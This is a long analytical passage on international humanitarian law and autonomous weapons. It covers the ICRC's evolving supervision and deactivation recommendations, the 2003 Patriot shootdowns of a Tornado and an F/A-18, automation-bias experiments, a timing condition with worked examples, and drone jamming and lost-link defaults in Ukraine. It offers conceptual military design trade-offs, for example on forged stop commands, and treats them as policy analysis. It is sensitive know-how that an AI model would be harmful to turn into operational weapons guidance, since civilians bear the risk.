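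This objection defeats any simple claim that the law already forbids weapons without an off switch. A reply has to show that autonomous weapons differ from shells in a way that matters, and the ICRC argues that they differ in what the user knows. The howitzer crew has chosen what to fire at, and the shell usually lands within a minute or two, so their judgement has little time to go out of date. The user of a loitering munition has chosen only a type of target, and the munition may circle for hours before it finds one.

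An autonomous weapon that can strike several times is also more like a howitzer than a shell. If a howitzer's first shell hits a school, the crew can cease fire. Deactivating an autonomous weapon after its first bad strike would do the same, but a weapon that nobody can deactivate is like a howitzer that keeps firing by itself.

The distinction does not neatly separate autonomous weapons from others. A cruise missile may fly for an hour or more, although a person has normally picked its target, often a building. A sensor-fused munition may search for only a few seconds before it fires, too short a time for an off switch to be useful. The ICRC's argument is therefore strong for weapons that stay active for a long time or make many strikes, but weak for those that finish within seconds of release.

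The ICRC can also cite an old precedent for treating weapons that stay active after release differently from shells. In 1907 states agreed on rules for automatic contact mines at sea, some of which required mines to be designed to become harmless when their users lost control of them. Opponents can cite the same precedent, because states created that requirement through a special treaty, which suggests that general law did not already impose it.

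### Whether a sound judgement at launch is enough

A commander might also argue that an attack's legality depends on what people could expect when they launched it. The ICRC agrees that proportionality works this way, and even writes that people can make legal assessments of an autonomous weapon's strikes only before activation, since the weapon needs no human input afterwards. A commander might, for example, confine an autonomous torpedo to a small, empty stretch of sea for twenty minutes, with good reason to believe that only enemy warships could trigger it. That commander has arguably complied with the law whether or not anyone supervises the torpedo.

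The ICRC's position contains some tension, because if people can judge the strikes only beforehand, it is unclear what the supervisor is supposed to judge later. The most sensible interpretation is that the commander approves every foreseeable strike at activation, and the supervisor then checks whether the assumptions behind that approval still hold.

On this interpretation, judgement at launch and supervision afterwards cover different risks. The commander has to account for reasonably foreseeable changes when launching the attack, and the duty to cancel covers the rest. The ICRC also quotes a study group of the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, which wrote in 2017 of an "obligation to continually validate the nature of a proposed target". An attacker who stopped monitoring the attack after launch could hardly meet that obligation.

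This reply is convincing for the truck and for most uses on land, but weaker for the torpedo. The commander would still have to cancel if a ferry unexpectedly entered the area and someone noticed, but this is unlikely in twenty minutes. It would be hard to argue from such an unlikely event that existing law requires every such torpedo to have a communication link.

### Existing law or a new rule

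The ICRC says its recommendations are based on existing law. It thinks a rigorous legal review, which Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for every new weapon, should already lead states to adopt many of the limits it wants.

Parts of the supervision requirement restate existing law. Someone who sees that an attack has become unlawful and can stop it must do so. A commander with a real choice of weapons must sometimes use the one that allows a human to intervene. States that accept Article 57 would find it hard to deny either duty, although they could argue about particular cases.

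The general design requirement goes further than Article 57, which applies to particular attacks. The ICRC wants every autonomous weapon to have these features before anyone plans an attack with it. As worded in 2021, the requirement would cover the torpedo in the empty sea as well as the munition over the road. Legal reviews would not necessarily lead to the same result, because reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit using the weapon in some or all circumstances. They could approve an unstoppable weapon for use only where that would be lawful.

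The 2025 wording is closer to existing law. The ICRC now asks states to ensure "to the maximum extent feasible" that a human user can effectively supervise the weapon, intervene in time and, where appropriate, deactivate it. This qualification resembles the one in Rule 19, and it allows for the autonomous weapons most similar to shells, which cannot be stopped once fired. But the requirement still adds to the duty to cancel, because it applies to designers and buyers, and applies even when nothing has gone wrong.

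The ICRC wants a treaty whichever view is right. If the requirement is new, states would have to agree on it, and it could take decades to emerge from settled practice. If it is already law, the ICRC thinks a treaty would still settle the disagreement between states and clarify what developers and users must do. A rule based on feasibility is particularly awkward for engineers because lawyers judge feasibility attack by attack, while engineers must decide whether to include a radio link years before anyone knows where the weapon will be used.

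Governments that consider existing law sufficient, such as Russia and the United States, can use the ICRC's argument to claim that a treaty would add nothing, because the duty to cancel already requires weapons that can be stopped. But a government can consistently claim this only if it accepts that existing law requires human supervision of autonomous weapons, and states have not agreed that it does. The disagreement over whether existing law is sufficient continued during the drafting in Geneva in 2026.

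## Effective supervision: what the operator has to see and understand

The duty to cancel an attack protects civilians only if someone notices that the attack has gone wrong. In 2021 the ICRC asked for "effective" supervision without listing what a supervisor must be able to notice, though its 2019 technical report gives more detail. Psychologists have also studied the problem for decades, partly because of accidents with a missile system operated by trained people.

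### What a supervisor needs

According to the ICRC's 2019 report, a person can effectively supervise an autonomous machine only with continuous situational awareness, enough time to intervene and a working way to do it. Situational awareness is generally defined as perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen in the near future. Hawley (2007) gives this definition in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a review of the US Army's efforts to fit the Patriot missile system to its operators.

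In the earlier truck example, the munition's supervisor has to see people climbing in, realise that they are families and that the truck still matches the target profile, and foresee that the munition is about to dive. Up-to-date video helps mostly with seeing the people. The rest depends on knowing what triggers the weapon, which the video doesn't show.

Projection is probably the hardest part. The ICRC noted that supervisors must predict how a machine will behave to judge when to step in, and that this requires predictable surroundings. Machine learning makes prediction harder because users often cannot find out how such software reaches its output. Image-recognition software has no concept of the objects it classifies, so it can make mistakes that no human would, such as labelling a cat as a football. A supervisor therefore can't predict where the software is likely to fail by asking what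 would confuse a person.

Some civilian rules cover what the operator has to see and understand, as well as emergency controls. California requires the test driver of a self-driving car to know the limitations of its technology. American federal policy, as the ICRC summarised it, requires the car to alert the driver when it malfunctions or the driver needs to take over. If there is no driver, a remote dispatcher should know the car's status at all times.

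A supervisor also needs spare attention and the authority to act. The ICRC counted limited attention span, stress and fatigue among the weaknesses of human control. It did not include authority in its list of conditions, but probably should have, because an operator who needs headquarters' permission to deactivate a weapon may not get it before the strike.

### How Patriot crews shot down two allied aircraft

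The Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them and helps plan the interception. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) draws on more than 35 years of work with the system to describe two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it an autonomous weapon.

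The Army adapted the Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriots operate at lower altitudes, where air traffic is denser and harder to identify, and the Army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. It changed its practice with the 1991 Gulf War, because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for people to control each step.

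Shortly before 3 a.m. on 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew's display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew fired and killed both airmen.

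The crew could have delayed firing, and the British board of inquiry thought the system would then probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had about a minute to decide according to the British account, or less than ten seconds according to Hawley's 2007 review. FlightGlobal reported that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks.

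They also had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay with a nearby battery, and they lacked the wider picture of the airspace. Nobody had loaded the codes for one of the IFF modes that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its crew did not know about. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was likely to have.

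Commanders then wanted a second look before any launch. As Hawley describes it, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters, who only wanted to prepare, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor found no ballistic missile, but it picked up a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

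Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Operators could still abort a missile in flight, and an Army board concluded that the director had enough evidence to abort. The director therefore had the authority and means to intervene but misunderstood what the weapon would do next.

A person decided to fire at the Tornado, so the Patriot was not strictly acting as an autonomous weapon that night. But the crew had to judge whether the computer had classified an object correctly, which is much of what a supervisor does. Supervising a weapon in automatic mode is harder in one respect, because the weapon fires if the supervisor hesitates.

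### What the inquiries found

The British board listed eight contributory factors. Most, including the classification criteria, rules of engagement, training and missing equipment, resulted from decisions other people had made before the Tornado appeared on the display. The American investigation blamed the failure of the aircraft's IFF and found no negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

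The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence over the whole campaign a substantial success because Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. But it found that the system's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. In this 30-day campaign, however, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

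With proportions like these, even a very accurate classifier can produce many false alarms. If it mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. American Patriot units actually fired on 11 tracks, and two of these engagements (18 per cent) destroyed allied aircraft. A crew that had learned to trust the symbol on the screen was badly prepared for errors this frequent.

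An Army board criticised training based on "rote drills" and called the Patriot system "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with so little preparation. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else had atrophied.

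Hawley, whose laboratory studied the accidents at the commanding general's request, traced them to the system's design. Operational tests had already shown that the computer sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught operators about it. *Machine Failing* (2024) attributes the malfunction to a disconnect between Army users and software contractors during development, and argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. If so, training crews to be more sceptical would have solved only part of the problem.

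### Experiments on trusting machines

Automation bias is the tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) warns that it can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice that should be followed. A supervisor needs to avoid both, since vetoing every strike would make the weapon useless.

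Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person judged ten partly or wholly obscured aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, participants then received advice, which was randomly correct or incorrect, and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and in both cases the adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing.

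Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The rate was presumably higher when the advice contradicted their first answer, since matching advice gave them no reason to switch. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for people with some, and 16 per cent for people with the most. Skill at the task also mattered. After AI advice, people who got every practice round right switched 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

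Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as a little knowledge producing overconfidence. The results fit this, but switching is an imperfect measure of bias, because it was right to switch when the first answer was wrong and the advice correct. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice from any source. They also deferred most often to the well-trained human analyst, which suggests that part of the effect is ordinary deference to expertise. A more useful result for training is that, among people who had done badly in practice, those who knew more about AI made better use of its advice, and their accuracy rose from around 50 per cent to nearly 70.

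The participants gave their own answer before receiving advice, but a Patriot crew sees the computer's classification first and has to find a reason to doubt it. The experiment may therefore understate how strongly a display influences its operator.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which people distinguished enemy combatants from civilians in a simulation and then heard a robot's opinion. Participants reversed their identifications when the robot disagreed, even though it disagreed at random. Whether the robot was physically present or on a screen made no difference, and a more humanlike appearance increased trust only modestly.

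Other work suggests that deference depends on the kind of question. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study from 2025, participants received advice on ethical dilemmas from a robot or a human. None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly, and several doubted that a computer could understand morality. But these were participants' own accounts of their reasoning, and people who doubt a machine's moral judgment may still rely on its radar.

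It is less clear whether officers are more susceptible than civilians. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the US Military Academy with the general public, gives two reasons to expect that they are. Fast-moving battles encourage officers to delegate, and the average officer may lack the technical knowledge to judge the risks. The paper also describes automation bias and algorithm aversion as insufficiently tested for military decision-support systems. The experiments therefore show that people can defer to bad advice in tasks like a supervisor's, but not how often trained crews do.

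### One person watching many weapons

In its 2019 report, the ICRC expected a shift from single robotic weapons to swarms of several hundred, and its 2021 recommendation set no limit on how many one person may supervise. If it takes six seconds to check the video from one munition, a supervisor can check each of ten munitions once a minute, but each of a hundred only once every ten minutes. In the truck example, the soldiers could get out, the families could get in and the munition could strike between two checks.

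Designers can reduce this load by having the software alert the supervisor whenever a munition finds a possible target. But alerts are likely to come in bursts, because vehicles travel in convoys and several munitions may find them at once. The supervisor would then have to divide their attention among many decisions. Software that flags only doubtful cases would reduce the number of alerts, but it would not flag targets it had misidentified with high confidence. The Tornado, for example, met all the computer's criteria for a missile.

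Supervisors also become less aware of what a system is doing when it mostly runs itself. Hawley reports that automation often leaves operators with less to do from moment to moment but more indicators to monitor. They notice abnormal events later and take longer to resume control than people who have been operating the system manually. A supervisor of many weapons may have to catch problems and resume control of one weapon after another, each in different surroundings.

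There is little direct evidence on how many systems one person can safely supervise. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 members of the public each guided numerous simulated aircraft past enemy fire, with routing advice from an AI that they could accept, reject or ignore. The experiment was about trust and blame, so it does not establish a safe number of aircraft per person. In a real case, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was monitoring 50 tracks at the time, which is a heavy load, but too much else went wrong that night to isolate its effect.

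Alternatively, the operator could supervise the group as a whole, watching the area and suspending every munition if civilians appeared. This takes less attention, but it works only if the area is small enough to watch and the commander is willing to stop the entire attack for one civilian bus. In some situations, close supervision does harm. Hawley accepts a high level of automation against a mass attack by ballistic missiles, because operators who insisted on checking each interception could be overwhelmed.

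### Whether the supervisor adds anything

Sceptics argue that a human supervisor may be there mainly for show. American air-defence systems have operated for about two decades under a requirement of "positive human control", which Hawley says nobody ever clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered the requirement met even by little more than a "warm body" at the console. He concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a report on operators of air-defence systems that covers the Patriot cases, expresses a similar view in its title.

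Boredom contributes to the problem. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre after the shootdowns, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to stay vigilant through long periods when nothing unusual happens.

A supervisor who cannot prevent a mistake may still take the blame for it. In the F/A-18 case, the Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley thought this was unwarranted because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The ICRC worried about the reverse, a "moral buffer" in which operators shift responsibility onto the machine. The Patriot cases don't show which danger is greater, because the American investigators cleared the crew that shot down the Tornado. The F/A-18 pilot's father, a former combat pilot, said he did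 not hold the soldiers responsible, according to an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

The accidents are evidence that supervisors can fail, not that they add nothing. Inquiries examine the aircraft that crews shot down, while a veto that prevents a mistake may leave little public record. Removing the people would not have saved either aircraft, because the Tornado matched the computer's criteria and the launcher that destroyed the F/A-18 fired automatically.

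Kahn and colleagues argue that organisations can reduce automation bias through training, design and processes. After 2003, the Army added cases like the two shootdowns to its training courses and taught operators to question the computer's classifications. But when it tested new Patriot software a few years later, Hawley's team found that similar friendly-fire errors were still "all-too-frequent". In 2017, Hawley wrote that they still occurred in tests, particularly when operators met situations they had not trained for. He blamed courses that were still too short and a personnel system that moved people on before they became proficient. The Army's changes were not enough, but it had largely not tried the longer, harder training that Hawley recommended.

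The case for better interfaces rests more on expert judgement than on measured results. The Defense Science Board wanted new software and displays that would give operators more control. The Army also tried a larger command post for each battalion, on the view that two people in a van could no longer run such engagements alone. The errors recurred in the same test, so the larger command post evidently did not solve the problem by itself. However, Hawley also found that the crews had not trained properly for the test.

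Limits on use prevent some mistakes before a supervisor has to catch them. The British board wanted criteria for anti-radiation missiles based on the known threat from Iraq, and the Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for friendly aircraft. Badly designed limits can introduce new errors, as happened with the standby launchers. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force imposed the strictest limit by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more allied aircraft in the campaign, but they also fired no more missiles. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission, and that luckily no more of them came.

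## Timely intervention: how much time and what connection a human needs

A supervisor who notices a mistake still has to stop the weapon before it does harm. The ICRC set no time limit for this, but "timely" can be defined for any weapon by comparing the time the supervisor has with the time they need.

### A condition for "timely"

An intervention can be timely only if

L − S > n + a + d + c + e

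The left side is the time available and the right side is the time needed:

- S is the moment when the supervisor could first see that a strike would be wrong. If the video arrives late, S is later too.
- L is the last useful moment, after which stopping the weapon no longer prevents the harm.
- n is the time the supervisor takes to notice the sign.
- a is the time to assess what it means.
- d is the time to decide, including any call to a superior for permission.
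- c is the time the command takes to reach the weapon.
- e is the time the weapon takes to respond.

The last moment when a human can usefully intervene often comes before impact. Nobody can recall a round once a gun has fired it, so the last chance to stop each round is at the moment of firing. A guided munition may be able to swerve away during its dive, but in the last second or two it would probably still land near the target. After launch, operators could still have aborted the Patriot interceptor that destroyed the F/A-18.

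*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) uses a similar measure for cyber weapons. It scores the time between an action becoming observable and becoming irreversible, from 0 if the two coincide to 1 if they are hours apart. It combines this score with others for understanding, prediction, override and audit, and gives time an illustrative weight of only 0.1. A weapon that nobody has time to stop could therefore score 0.9 out of 1. The combined score is a poor measure of human control, because people can't use an override if they don't have time.

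### Two worked examples

The figures in these examples are illustrative. Suppose a friendly aircraft flies towards a warship at 300 metres a second, and the ship's defence gun is in automatic mode. The aircraft appears on the supervisor's display 6 kilometres away, on a route that should identify it as friendly. The gun opens fire at 1.8 kilometres, so the supervisor has 14 seconds to stop the gun from firing. A missile that appeared at the same distance and speed would hit the ship in 20 seconds.

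Suppose a loitering munition circles over a road for thirty minutes, looking for a type of truck. Its video takes four seconds to reach the supervisor, and commands take four seconds to get back. The dive lasts 15 seconds, and breaking it off helps only up to three seconds before impact. In the "early sign" case, families climb into a truck in full view two minutes before the munition starts to dive at it. In the "late sign" case, trees hide the truck and its passengers until the dive begins.

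| Seconds | Ship's gun | Munition, early sign | Munition, late sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available (L − S) | 14 | 128 | 8 |
| Notice (n) | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Assess (a) | 6 | 15 | 5 |
| Decide (d) | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| Transmit (c) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Take effect (e) | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Time needed | 10.5 | 50 | 14 |
| Margin | 3.5 | 78 | −6 |

The gun's supervisor stops it in time only because the sign came early. If the first sign were a radio call from the pilot at 3.6 kilometres, the supervisor would have six seconds instead of 14. The gun would then fire for four and a half seconds before the stop took effect, or more than 330 rounds at the Phalanx's rate of fire.

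In the late case, the supervisor has only eight seconds to prevent the strike, even though the munition stays in the air for thirty minutes in both cases. A faster link would reduce the delay in both the video and the command. With a delay of half a second each way, the supervisor would have 11.5 seconds and need 10.5. Alternatively, designers could make the munition wait ten seconds between selecting a target and diving, which would give the supervisor enough time even with the slow link. But a real military target might drive under cover during the wait.

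The figures for human response times are the least certain. Some measurements come from research on self-driving cars, whose drivers have to take back control when the software reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases. Average takeover times in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task averaged 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic.

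These times end at the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. A weapon's supervisor usually has to work out what an object is and whether striking it would be lawful, so the times are probably closer to a minimum than a realistic estimate.

Some drivers take much longer than average, so Liang and colleagues propose giving each driver the predicted takeover time plus a buffer. A weapon designed for the average supervisor would also leave slower ones too little time. A tired supervisor could easily use up the gun's margin of 3.5 seconds. But drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm, and supervisors could do the same if a munition alerted them to every distant truck.

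### How limits on use change the available time

Limiting the area where a weapon may strike lets the supervisor spot civilians at risk sooner. Suppose a munition may strike only along a two-kilometre stretch of road, and the supervisor can also watch the kilometre of road beyond each end. A bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour is then visible for a minute before it can trigger a strike. If the munition may search the whole district, the supervisor might first see the bus when the munition is already diving at it.

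A limit on the number of strikes gives the supervisor more time to prevent the next one. If a weapon must stop after each strike until a person re-enables it, the supervisor has as long as necessary. Based on the times in the "late sign" column, a weapon that struck every five seconds without such a limit would make three more strikes after a first mistake before the supervisor could stop it.

Limiting how long an autonomous weapon operates should help its supervisor notice changes sooner, because there are fewer to catch and a person can watch closely for twenty minutes more easily than for eight hours. It does not directly lengthen the time before any particular strike.

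A faster aircraft leaves the supervisor less time to intervene. If the aircraft in the first example flew at 600 metres a second, the supervisor would have seven seconds instead of 14 but would still need 10.5. Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that autonomous systems may need to be designed and used "at human speed", and that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. That second requirement is demanding for a defence gun, whose crew can do much of its useful work beforehand by keeping friendly aircraft out of the gun's range.

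Swarms mainly increase the time a supervisor needs. If three munitions alert one supervisor at the same moment, and each case takes nine seconds to notice, assess and decide, the third decision comes after 27 seconds. With the slow link, the third munition stops after 32 seconds.

The supervisor may also have less warning if the drones decide among themselves when to strike. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* relays a Wall Street Journal account of a night mission in 2025 in which three Ukrainian drones flew towards a Russian position and jointly chose the moment to strike. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, warn that a swarm's "reasoning" may be too alien for people to oversee the swarm while it operates.

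### Weapons that keep attacking without a link

Jamming can make it impossible for a supervisor to intervene in time. If the video feed stops, the supervisor cannot see signs of a mistake, and if the command to deactivate the weapon cannot get through, the supervisor cannot stop it. A munition that circles for hours is then no easier to stop than one that strikes at once. Armed forces want autonomy partly for these situations, so it is most useful to them when a human has little chance of intervening.

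In Operation Spider's Web in June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers deep inside Russia. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), open-source autopilot software kept the drones on their paths when pilots temporarily lost the signal. Ukraine's security service, quoted by Janes, said that when some drones lost their signal, they continued along a planned route using artificial intelligence and detonated automatically after reaching a "specifically designated target".

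If people had designated the individual aircraft, these drones were not autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition. The risk of continuing the attack was also fairly low, since a bomber parked at an air base is unlikely to become a civilian object while a drone is on its way. But once the signal was lost, the pilots could not have called off the attack for any reason.

In 24 Канал's *Навіть попри те, що росіяни глушать зв'язок* (2026), an analyst from a Ukrainian drone regiment described growing use of drones that can complete a mission after Russian jamming cuts the operator's link. One Ukrainian manufacturer, TAF Drones, sells a "Last Mile module" for this purpose. Wood and colleagues point out that the operator may control such a drone directly for most of its flight, with autonomy in reserve in case that control is lost.

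Russia has apparently used attack drones that have no link to an operator. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of a drone that killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Ukrainian investigators found that drones in the attack had cameras and small computers but no antennas. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where its software picked the final target, for instance propane tanks. If so, no supervisor could have seen the people there or sent a command to stop. The account relies on Ukrainian officials and experts, and the published photographs do not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

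Ukrainian analysts found a similar design in another Russian drone, the V2U. According to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, intercepted examples lacked the communication parts an operator would need to control them, and the drones appeared to select targets independently. Weapons like these are deliberately built to operate without human supervision.

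Armed forces can deal with jamming without resorting to autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reported that these now make up 70 per cent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. Cables are limited in length and can break, so they would not have suited an attack deep inside Russia. On a road near the front, they may let an operator watch and intervene despite heavy jamming.

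### What a weapon should do when it loses contact

Designers have to decide in advance what a weapon does when its link fails. They can choose among four basic defaults, and each has a cost:

- Continue: the attack can still succeed, but nobody can correct it. The danger is greatest when the weapon is no longer where its user intended.
- Return: the user may recover the weapon, but it needs enough fuel and reliable navigation, and it brings a live warhead back over friendly troops. Many one-way munitions cannot land safely.
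- Loiter without striking: this suits short interruptions, because the supervisor can resume control when the signal comes back. Meanwhile the weapon uses fuel and air defences can shoot at it, and it still needs another default for when the fuel runs low.
- End the mission: the weapon makes no further strikes, but the user loses it along with the attack. It may also injure people where it comes down, especially if its warhead is still live.

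Drone strikes on Kyiv are a recent example of the danger of continuing. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Zelenskyy, said in December 2026 that Russian drones knocked off target over the city now strike wherever they happen to be (Stanovych 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*). This is relevant even if the drones were not selecting targets autonomously. The enemy's countermeasures can divert a weapon from a military base to a city, where a default that looked acceptable over the base may be deadly.

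The other three defaults give the enemy a reason to jam communications. For example, if every munition turns back when it loses contact, the enemy can defeat a whole attack with a jammer. A commander facing a capable enemy will therefore be tempted to choose "continue", even where civilians are present.

A mixed rule for lost contact could reduce the drawbacks. For example, a munition could continue if a person had confirmed the individual target and the dive had begun. Otherwise, it could loiter for two minutes and then end its mission. In a small, empty stretch of sea, the commander might reasonably let it continue for longer. Swarms need another rule, because a drone can lose contact with the rest of the swarm as well as with its operator. Wood and colleagues treat the behaviour of armed drones in that situation as an unresolved concern.

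### False stop commands

Armed forces also object that an enemy could attack the channel used to stop a weapon. An enemy who cannot shoot down a munition might jam the channel or send a false command through it. The concern is reasonable, and the ICRC itself acknowledged in 2021 that an enemy can jam, cut or hack the links to remote-controlled drones.

Livingstone (2026) reported in *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* that Lithuania had detailed how Russia steers Ukrainian drones onto allied territory. This is evidence that an enemy can redirect a drone, but not that anyone has forged a stop command. Removing the stop channel would not necessarily prevent such redirection, because a drone without a command link can still follow false navigation signals. The ICRC counts hacking and spoofing among the general dangers of autonomous weapons. If an enemy diverts a weapon, its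 owner has another reason to want a way to stop it.

The harm from forged commands also depends on which commands the channel accepts. An enemy who can send new targets could turn the weapon on its owner's troops or on civilians. If the channel accepts only "stop", forging a command gains the enemy little more than jamming a weapon that ends its mission when it loses contact. Designers can make forgery harder by requiring each command to carry a cryptographic signature and a time stamp, so that the enemy cannot record a command and replay it later.

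A false stop could be disastrous for a ship under missile attack. But the crew can switch off its gun from a console on board, which an enemy would find much harder to reach than a radio link to a distant drone. For a drone, a false stop usually means only a lost munition and a missed target.

### The objection from speed

Waiting for a human can mean losing the engagement. Suppose the warship's crew had to authorise each shot, and a missile appeared 6 kilometres away, travelling at 600 metres a second. It would reach the ship in ten seconds, but the crew would need the 10.5 seconds shown in the table. Letting the gun fire unless someone stops it avoids this delay, but leaves the supervisor too little time to correct a mistake.

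An adversary may not accept the delay that human supervision can cause. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) describes an operator who can override a weapon's choice of target but has very little time to do so, while the adversary's autonomous weapon operates without such a restriction. The paper concludes that operators need guidelines on when to override. Guidelines could help operators decide faster, but they would not slow down the adversary's weapon.

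The ICRC replies that speed does not excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have allowed. This argument does not rule out the ship's gun, but it is much stronger against a fast autonomous munition used to attack trucks on a road. If the commander could have used a cable-controlled drone with an operator watching, there was no time to intervene because of the weapon the commander chose.

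Between these cases, the answer depends on what counts as feasible, which depends partly on the enemy's equipment. If one side's munitions find and strike artillery within seconds, the other side will argue that a human-controlled drone is too slow to protect its guns. Each side could then use the other's speed to justify reducing human control. The ICRC warned in 2021 that faster targeting risks escalation and loss of control.

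The fighting in Ukraine does not yet show that human control is generally too slow. In June, Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that operators still flew the drones manually towards their targets, with neural networks guiding the last stretch, and that full autonomy was hardly desirable militarily even where it was technically possible. The attack in Zaporizhzhia came three weeks later, but the drones there were part of an experiment, and their target was a petrol station, which is stationary and would have left an operator time to decide.

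## Deactivation by a human, and self-destruction where no human can intervene

The ICRC's 2021 recommendation had no rule for autonomous weapons that nobody can stop in time. In 2024 the ICRC proposed requiring such weapons to destroy or disable themselves, an idea it took from the law on mines.

### How the ICRC changed its wording

The ICRC turned its 2021 recommendations into draft treaty language in its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, a reply dated 19 March 2024 to the UN General Assembly's request for views on autonomous weapons. It reused much of that language in October 2025.

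| | May 2021 | March 2024 | October 2025, final list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Effective human supervision | A human user's ability to supervise effectively, "to the maximum extent feasible" | As in 2024 |
| Intervention | Timely | The user's ability to intervene in time, with the same qualifier | As in 2024 |
| Deactivation | Timely | The user's ability to deactivate in time "where appropriate", with the same qualifier | As in 2024 |
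| If no human can stop the weapon | Nothing | Self-destruction or self-neutralization, and back-up self-deactivation | Self-destruction or self-neutralization |
| Targets | Limits, such as only military objectives by nature | Only military objectives by nature | As in 2024 |
| Civilians | Limits, such as no civilians present | Limits, including to avoid concentrations of civilians | No civilians present |

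The 2024 wording settles two questions that the 2021 clause left open. A human must be able to deactivate the weapon, so an automatic shutdown does not count as deactivation. The human needs only the ability to do this, so not every weapon has to be switched off.

"Where appropriate" makes sense because a veto is sometimes enough. But the ICRC did not specify who judges what is appropriate, and a government could argue that deactivation is never appropriate for some weapons.

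"To the maximum extent feasible" is a larger concession because it applies to supervision and intervention as well as deactivation. The ICRC (2019) had called all three "absolute minimum requirements", which they no longer are if they apply only as far as feasible.

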